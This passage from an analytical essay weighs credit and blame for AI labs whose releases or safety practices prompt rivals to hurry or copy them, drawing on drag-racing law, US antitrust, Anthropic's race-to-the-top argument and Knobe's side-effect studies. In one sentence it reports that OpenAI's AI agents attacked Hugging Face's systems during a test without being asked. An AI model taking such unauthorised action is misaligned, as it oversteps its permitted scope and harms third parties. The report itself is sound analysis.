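Similar release dates prove very little, since companies often learn to build the same thing at about the same time. It also isn't enough that each company expects the other to respond, though the judges in *Seed* came close to saying it is. By that standard, two petrol stations that watch each other's prices would have agreed to fix them. American courts have long refused to infer a price-fixing agreement from parallel behaviour alone. They also look for evidence such as conduct that would make no sense for either company unless it was counting on the other's cooperation. That is a good standard for laboratories too. A laboratory might hurry to keep its customers without any agreement,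 but it would be hard to explain without one why it gave a rival notice of every safeguard it planned to drop.

### Where the comparison fails

A street race is a crime from the start. The Iowa Legislature's *Drag racing prohibited* (2011) defines it as competing above the speed limit on a public road, and bans both racing and helping others to race. Bystanders gain nothing from a race, so a court does not have to ask whether it was worth the danger, and can treat the decision to take part as wrong in itself. Building a useful AI model is lawful, and the model might save patients' lives, so A's decision to launch it might be justified.

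This difference helps A less than it seems to. The law allows two drivers to travel on the same road at the same time, and even to each try to get home first, but it forbids them to do so at a speed that endangers other people. Likewise, we can accept that A and B are entitled to compete and still object when they start dropping tests.

Street racers can also stop easily, and if either of two drivers slows down, the race is over. A laboratory that stops loses staff and investors, and several others may carry on without it. Stopping therefore hurts a laboratory more than it hurts a driver, and may achieve less. That gives the laboratory a better excuse for continuing than McFadden had, but it also gives it a reason to think harder before starting, just as a driver who knew his brakes were very slow should not enter a race.

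Harm from AI could also be harder to trace than harm from a street race. When a street racer's crash kills bystanders, the survivors know within seconds whose car hit them. An AI disaster might come years after the decisions that led to it and have many causes. Being unable to tell which company's haste was to blame would not be evidence that the companies had agreed to anything, so it would not be a reason to treat them all as participants. The New York juries did treat all the gunmen as participants when the ballistics tests failed, but they had evidence that each one had accepted a fight.

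### Coordination and competition law

A might also be to blame for never trying to reach an agreement with B. Suppose that before its announcement A calls B and offers to share its safety tests if B keeps to six months. If there is a one-in-ten chance that B will agree, the call reduces the risk that A imposes from 6% to 5.4%. That is a large benefit from one phone call when the disaster would kill many people. If A doesn't call, its announcement is harder to justify, because A had an easy way to reduce the risk.

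This makes A more to blame for its own act but not complicit in B's decision, since failing to talk a rival out of something is not taking part in it. A would also have less reason to call if B had already turned down several such offers, or had used earlier conversations to find out what A was planning.

A's lawyers might advise against the call. American law has prohibited agreements that unreasonably restrain trade since 1890, and an agreement between A and B to delay their models could be one of them, because it would deprive customers of better products. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The judges refused to consider whether competition was bad for engineering,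 because they thought Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

The engineers' defence is close to the one that A and B would offer for an agreement to slow down. If the two companies agree to spend longer on testing, they may therefore have to defend the agreement in court, yet they can speed up in response to each other for years without breaking any competition law.

Still, much of what A could do is lawful or carries little legal risk. It can decide on its own to test for six months and announce that decision. It can publish its safety tests for everyone to use, which is far less likely to break the law than agreeing with competitors on a release date. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all, because American courts protect such requests even when the companies making them would profit from the result. The executives who called in 2026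 for developers to slow down together could therefore ask for a law without first making a private deal.

Competition law may excuse A for not agreeing with B on a date, but it doesn't excuse A for keeping its safety tests secret or for opposing a common rule. A can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. If A never asked, its claim that the law prevented it from coordinating with B is a weak excuse.

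## Anthropic: credit and blame for rivals' responses

Seven former OpenAI researchers founded the AI developer Anthropic in 2021. According to Dubach's summary in *Two Anthropics* (2026), they thought powerful AI would arrive whether or not careful laboratories helped to build it, so careful laboratories had to stay among the leaders, where their example would lead rivals to raise their standards.

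The first part of this is close to Altman's argument for founding OpenAI. The second part is a prediction that rivals will freely make good choices. When OpenAI or Google hurries, Anthropic's defenders can say that the rival chose to. But a rival that copies Anthropic's safety practices has also chosen to do so, so it is not obvious how Anthropic could take credit for the copying and escape blame for the hurry.

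### The race to the top

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. It argues that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who stayed far behind the leaders would be studying the wrong systems. Anthropic also warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy AI. It said it generally didn't publish research that made models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress.

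This is an argument for doing safety research on advanced models, with little about anyone else's behaviour. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the document, Matuschak complains that it does not discuss how the company's actions will affect other laboratories or why they would pay attention to its safety work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave a fuller answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), which describes three ways a careful company can improve the others. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract good staff, which encourages competitors to match those practices. Its published analyses of the risks also help the public oversee the industry. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it could make the total risk from AI lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

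His best example is recruitment. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This counts as triggering because it gives rivals a motive, and it relies on the same competition for staff that set OpenAI and DeepMind against each other in 2015.

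The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this method but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they don't much care about, which will give competitors a false idea of what matters to recruits (Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A bigger problem is that the evidence comes from Amodei, who has not said which companies changed what.

Amodei also admits that his strategy has a drawback. A company in the lead can do more to raise its rivals' standards, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore cannot claim that it did not foresee acceleration.

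### Evidence that rivals copied Anthropic

Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic says it began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Releasing it early could have brought the company a lot of money and attention, so Anthropic deserves some credit for waiting.

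Any credit Anthropic gets for holding Claude back is for its own restraint, since rivals could not copy a decision they didn't know about. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding Claude back. One commenter on an online forum guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, a company can provoke a rival even without releasing its model, but the commenter offered no evidence and gave the guess only about a 30% chance.

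Forum readers discussing *Anthropic core views on AI safety* also argued about why Anthropic eventually deployed Claude. One thought deployment would only feed an arms race. Another recalled that deployment began about two months after Anthropic's biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt, and about a month before Google invested. The timing suggests Anthropic needed money, but it doesn't show that its stated reason for deploying Claude was false.

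In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it said it would delay development that might be dangerous. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

The order of events fits the claim that rivals copied Anthropic, but Dubach points out that the companies may have developed similar policies under similar pressure from regulators. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had also been promoting them across the industry.

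Companies responding to a common cause can also copy each other. Governments may have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their policies, while Anthropic's example influenced the contents. Anthropic would then deserve some credit for the contents but much less for the policies' existence. It might also deserve credit for showing governments that companies could write such a policy, though this effect would depend on the governments' choices as well as the rivals'.

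Pressure from customers may be another common cause. *Don't rely on a race to the top* observes that people get upset when a model is unreliable, which pressures its developer to fix it whether or not a competitor sets a good example. This pressure better explains why developers fix faults that users notice than why they adopt policies about catastrophes that no customer has yet experienced.

The best evidence for copying is from September 2026. Two months earlier, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited this attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI as reasons for the whole industry to slow down. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's. The Indian Express'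 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his explanation that the evaluators could check whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

Altman replied on 12 September, calling the commitment "a great idea" and adding "we will do the same", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because a rival named the practice, said where he had got it and promised to match it. But the attack on Hugging Face was a common cause, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of AI for weeks. OpenAI might therefore have tightened its oversight anyway, though it is less likely that it would have promised this particular measure that day without Anthropic's commitment.

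On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They cover short pilot projects, the evaluators can't read staff's internal messages, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which it had signed on 29 September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

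So the promise spread within a day, but OpenAI carried out only part of it and credited someone else. Anthropic may still have had some influence, since its commitment came before the Accord. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has not given its own evaluators everything it promised either, and rivals that copy a practice may copy the weaker version they see.

### Evidence that Anthropic sped its rivals up

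The case against Anthropic starts with work its founders did before the company existed. In 2019 several of them worked out "scaling laws", which let developers predict how much a model will improve with more training data and computing power. The same team then led OpenAI's effort to train GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. Critics in the AI safety community argue that by publishing this work, people who said they worried about AI showed the rest of the industry how to build it faster.

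This would be enabling as well as triggering, and there is some evidence that rivals responded. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into large language models. She also reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its models as fast as possible, though not to release them immediately, while some of his colleagues preferred to go more gradually. But Google's leaders did not commit to large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them.

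Anthropic as a company cannot be responsible for what its founders did at OpenAI, and the founders shared those decisions with people who stayed there, such as Altman and Sutskever. The history matters more as evidence that the founders could foresee rivals' responses, because people who had seen GPT-3 attract competitors had good reason to expect that a successful Anthropic model would too.

Critics also say that Anthropic soon competed on capabilities as well as safety. In 2023 it told investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would cost a billion dollars over eighteen months. It later became one of the first companies to offer an AI system that could operate a computer by itself. Some of these critics accept that none of its early products was a major advance. They also accept that it was less reckless than OpenAI, but object that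 this is too low a standard.

The sharpest dispute concerned Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and which matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests. Some supporters had understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. *Core views on AI safety* is vaguer, stating only that Anthropic did not wish to advance the rate of progress and aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities.

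In the forum debate about the release, one participant suggested that if OpenAI launched its next model three months early, it would probably cut product development or safety testing. It could hardly cut training, because the model had to be better than Claude 3. This matches the example of A and B almost exactly, but it was conjecture, and the participant doubted that Claude 3 would make OpenAI release anything sooner. OpenAI also already had a reason to hurry, because Google had published strong results for its Gemini Ultra model before Claude 3 appeared.

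In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the policy that its rivals were supposed to copy. Purnell reports in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* that the company would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This revision is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race to the top, because Anthropic's leaders know a lot about how competitors respond to their example. If they had expected competitors to match a pause, they would have had less reason to make pausing depend on having a lead. Perhaps they expected rivals to copy practices that were easy to adopt, but not one that might make them lose the race. OpenAI's treatment of outside evaluators is consistent with this, since the company accepted their help but didn't give them the most intrusive kind of access.

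The revised policy also resembles the 2013 racing model, in which the leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic is now released from its promise to wait if a competitor catches up. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. So one could argue that Anthropic was copying OpenAI in a race to the bottom.

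Anthropic attributed the revision partly to a change in the policy environment, which could be a common cause of several companies' decisions. If governments had become less interested in safety, every developer would have found it harder to justify expensive restraint. That explanation may be right, but Anthropic can't apply it only to its own retreat. Regulation may also explain why companies adopted safeguards in the first place, if its weakness explains why they dropped them.

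In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it went to court after the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Dubach describes. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose business over its principles, but not that anyone else will.

Amodei's call for a slower industry does not show that Anthropic has stopped speeding it up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applied equally to all companies could protect its lead. This is a reason to let somebody else set the pace, but the proposal could still be good.

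The evidence that Anthropic in particular made its rivals hurry is about as weak as the evidence that it made them careful. ChatGPT and the investment that followed it would have kept OpenAI and Google moving quickly anyway. Dubach suggests comparing how fast capabilities and safety practices spread between companies, and thinks capabilities were spreading faster up to May 2026. That comparison is useful for judging the industry, but it doesn't show how much of either kind of spreading was due to Anthropic.

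### If free choices cut off blame, they cut off credit

Suppose, though, that we had much better evidence, and knew that OpenAI had copied a safety practice from Anthropic and had also shortened its testing because of Claude. OpenAI's managers chose freely both times. If their free choice relieves Anthropic of responsibility for the shorter tests, it seems it must also deprive Anthropic of credit for the safety practice.

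Under the symmetry argument, Anthropic could still deserve more credit than blame, either because it prevented more danger than it provoked or because rivals were more likely to copy it than to race against it. But the freedom of a rival's choice cannot make the difference, because rivals choose freely whether they copy or race.

Amodei does not seem to make the mistake this argument identifies. When he describes a "tension" between pulling rivals upward and accelerating the field, he treats acceleration as a downside of his strategy, though he has not said how large he thinks that downside is. The argument is a stronger objection to people who credit Anthropic with every safety framework in the industry and then say that how fast OpenAI moves is up to OpenAI.

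Anthropic might argue that it deserves credit for competitors' good practices because the market forces competitors to adopt them. Amodei writes of using "market-like forces" to induce responsible behaviour. But if losing recruits forces a company to improve its safety policy, losing customers may force it to shorten its tests. The argument that competitors can't resist the market would therefore give Anthropic blame for the shorter tests as well as credit for the better policies.

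A better reply distinguishes enabling rivals' choices from triggering them. Anthropic enables rivals to adopt safety methods by publishing them, but releasing a new version of Claude mostly triggers rivals to speed up by giving them a reason to hurry. If people are more responsible for what they enable than for what they trigger, Anthropic might deserve credit when rivals copy its methods and less blame when they speed up.

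This works for some of Anthropic's research. It doesn't work for the recruits who tell other companies why they turned those companies down, or for Altman's pledge, because in those cases OpenAI already had the means and Anthropic gave it a motive. A new model can also enable rivals by showing them what is possible.

### The chairman and the environment

Anthropic wanted its rivals to copy its safety practices, and presumably did not want them to hurry. Many people think this difference in intention matters, and that a person deserves credit for a good result only if she intended it but can deserve blame for a bad result she merely foresaw.

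The philosopher Joshua Knobe found something like this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two versions of a short story about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The second version replaces "harm" with "help".

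The chairman's attitude was the same in both stories, but 82% of those who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally.

Knobe then gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to the top of a hill. Depending on the version, he doesn't care that the move will put them in danger or that it will take them out of it. 77% said he intentionally put them in danger, and 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. Across both experiments, participants who read about a bad effect gave an average of 4.8 for blame on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who read about a good effect gave an average of 1.4 for praise on the same scale.

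In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated the chairman experiment with thousands of people in many countries and found a difference at least as large as in the original.

The meaning of this effect is less certain. When Guglielmo and Malle (2010) asked people to choose the most accurate of several descriptions of what the chairman did, most chose to say he had harmed the environment *knowingly*, and hardly anyone chose "intentionally". Other researchers found that fewer people call the harm intentional when the person responsible regrets it. The chairman's contempt for the environment may therefore account for part of the effect, and Anthropic's leaders do not show such contempt when they talk about acceleration.

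The chairman's programme also affects the environment directly, without anyone else having to choose freely to harm or help it after he acts. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether such a choice would reduce his responsibility. And it records what people say about blame, which may be mistaken.

If Knobe's participants were right, credit requires intention while blame requires only foresight. Anthropic could then claim credit for rivals copying it, because it intended them to, but it could also be blamed for accelerating the field, because it foresaw that being ahead would do so. Under this rule, an indifferent company can't take credit for good side effects, and good intentions don't excuse a company from blame for bad ones it foresaw.

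To credit Anthropic for rivals' good responses without blaming it for their harmful ones, its defenders need the principle that people are not to blame for harms they merely foresee. Hardly anyone believes this. A factory owner who knows his chimney is poisoning a village can't excuse himself by saying he only wanted to make paint. Even under the doctrine of double effect, people can't ignore the harms they merely foresee.

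On Blomberg's view of recklessness, Anthropic would still be less to blame than a company that hoped its rivals would ship something dangerous. This difference depends on what Anthropic wanted, so it would be just as large if the danger came from a fault in Claude rather than a rival's product.

### Whether praise and blame differ anyway

Blomberg discusses only wrongdoing and deliberately leaves aside praise for another person's good actions, so the symmetry argument goes further than his. Someone could accept everything he says about Stringer and still think credit works differently from blame.

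Credit and blame do differ in some ways. People deserve blame for breaking promises but little praise for keeping them, because they were already obliged to keep them. The philosopher Susan Wolf has argued that people who could not have acted otherwise may deserve praise for doing right but do not deserve blame for doing wrong. These differences may well be real, but they concern how demanding a person's duties are and whether she could have acted otherwise. Neither explains why OpenAI's freedom should protect Anthropic from blame without also reducing its credit.

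People seem more willing to trace bad acts back to those who provoked them than to trace good acts back to those who inspired them. If a teacher taunted a pupil until he hit someone, we would readily hold the teacher responsible. But when a pupil makes a great discovery, we give most of the credit to the pupil rather than to her old teacher. If this habit is justified, Anthropic should get less credit for safety practices that rivals copy than blame for an equal amount of acceleration that it provokes.

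The teacher still gets some credit, which is a problem for the view that another person's free choice removes the first agent's responsibility. We thank people for setting a good example even though everyone who followed it was free not to. If people can earn credit for inspiring others, it would be strange if they could never be blamed for provoking them.

Most of these questions matter more to people judging a company afterwards than to the company deciding what to do. To work out whether entering the field will make the public safer, a company has to estimate how much danger its rivals will add and remove in response. Any danger they remove makes the public safer, even if the company deserves no praise for it.

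### A discount that hurts the careful company

We can see this by changing the earlier example in which A's founders are deciding whether to enter. There, A reduced the danger through its own work. Suppose now that it does so only by getting rivals to copy its safety practices. The figures are again invented:

- A's own model would add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe.
- A's entry would provoke rivals into adding 3 points.
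- Rivals that copied A's practices would remove 5 points.

If A enters, total risk falls by 1 point, because A and the rivals it hurries add 4 points and the copying removes 5. On this basis, A's founders have a good reason to enter.

Let *w* again be the weight that the founders give to whatever passes through a rival's free choice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). They now have to apply it to the copying as well as the hurry. The danger counted against entry is 1 + 3*w*, the benefit is 5*w*, and entry passes only if

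5*w* > 1 + 3*w*

which means that *w* must be greater than 0.5.

| Weight on rivals' choices (*w*) | Danger counted (1 + 3*w*) | Benefit counted (5*w*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Entry fails |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | Entry fails |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Entry breaks even |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 3.75 | Entry passes |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Entry passes |

Giving rivals' choices a low weight makes entry look worse here than it is, whereas in the earlier example it made entry look better. This is because A directly causes the 1 point of risk from its own model, so that point is not discounted. Rivals' copying removes 5 points of risk and their hurry adds 3, for a net benefit of 2 points. If the founders count only a quarter of that benefit, they get 0.5 points, which is less than the risk from their own model.

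A company that exists to make its rivals safer therefore has more to lose than an ordinary company if responsibility is discounted for effects that depend on other people's free choices. Nearly everything that Anthropic claims to achieve for the industry depends on such choices, such as a competitor adopting its methods, a regulator borrowing from its policy or a recruit mentioning it when turning down a job elsewhere. If Anthropic gets little credit for the results, it should be judged mainly as a company that builds powerful AI and takes more care over it than others might.

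The founders could try to weight rivals' responses differently, counting in full the risk that rivals remove by copying them and ignoring the risk that rivals add by hurrying. But if rivals copied much less and removed only 2 points, entry would raise the total risk by 2 points. The founders' calculation would still favor entry, because it would count 2 points removed against 1 added.

A promise to protect the public could justify giving the hurry and the copying unequal weights, but this would work against A, because the hurry would count in full whatever weight the copying was given. The danger would then be 4 points, and entry would pass only if more than 80% (4/5) of the copying's effect counted.

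Common causes also reduce A's share of both credit and blame. Suppose that regulation would have produced half of the copying anyway, and that ChatGPT would have produced half of the hurry. A then removes 2.5 points through its rivals and adds 1.5, plus 1 from its own model, so entry only breaks even, even if effects through rivals count in full. Defenders of Anthropic who dismiss the acceleration as something that would have happened anyway should consider that the same may be true of the safety frameworks.

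An entrant that stays slightly behind the leader may also be copied almost as much while hurrying its rivals less. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Suppose that by staying slightly behind, A reduced the copying from 5 points to 4 but the provocation from 3 to 1. Entry would then lower the total risk by 2 points instead of 1, and would pass with any weight above a third. Mowshowitz similarly argues that since a company can race to the top from second place, racing for the lead as well is not worth it, particularly if even the safest company is not safe enough.

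Anthropic would answer that it needs the most advanced models for its safety research and the revenue to pay for them. In 2022 it studied Claude without releasing it, which partly rebuts the point about research. The point about revenue is harder to rebut, because training costs have risen enormously since then, and a company that doesn't release its best model may not be able to afford the next one. But if Anthropic has to lead the market to pay for its research, the acceleration it causes counts against that research, and the benefits of rivals' copying have to be that much larger to make up for it.
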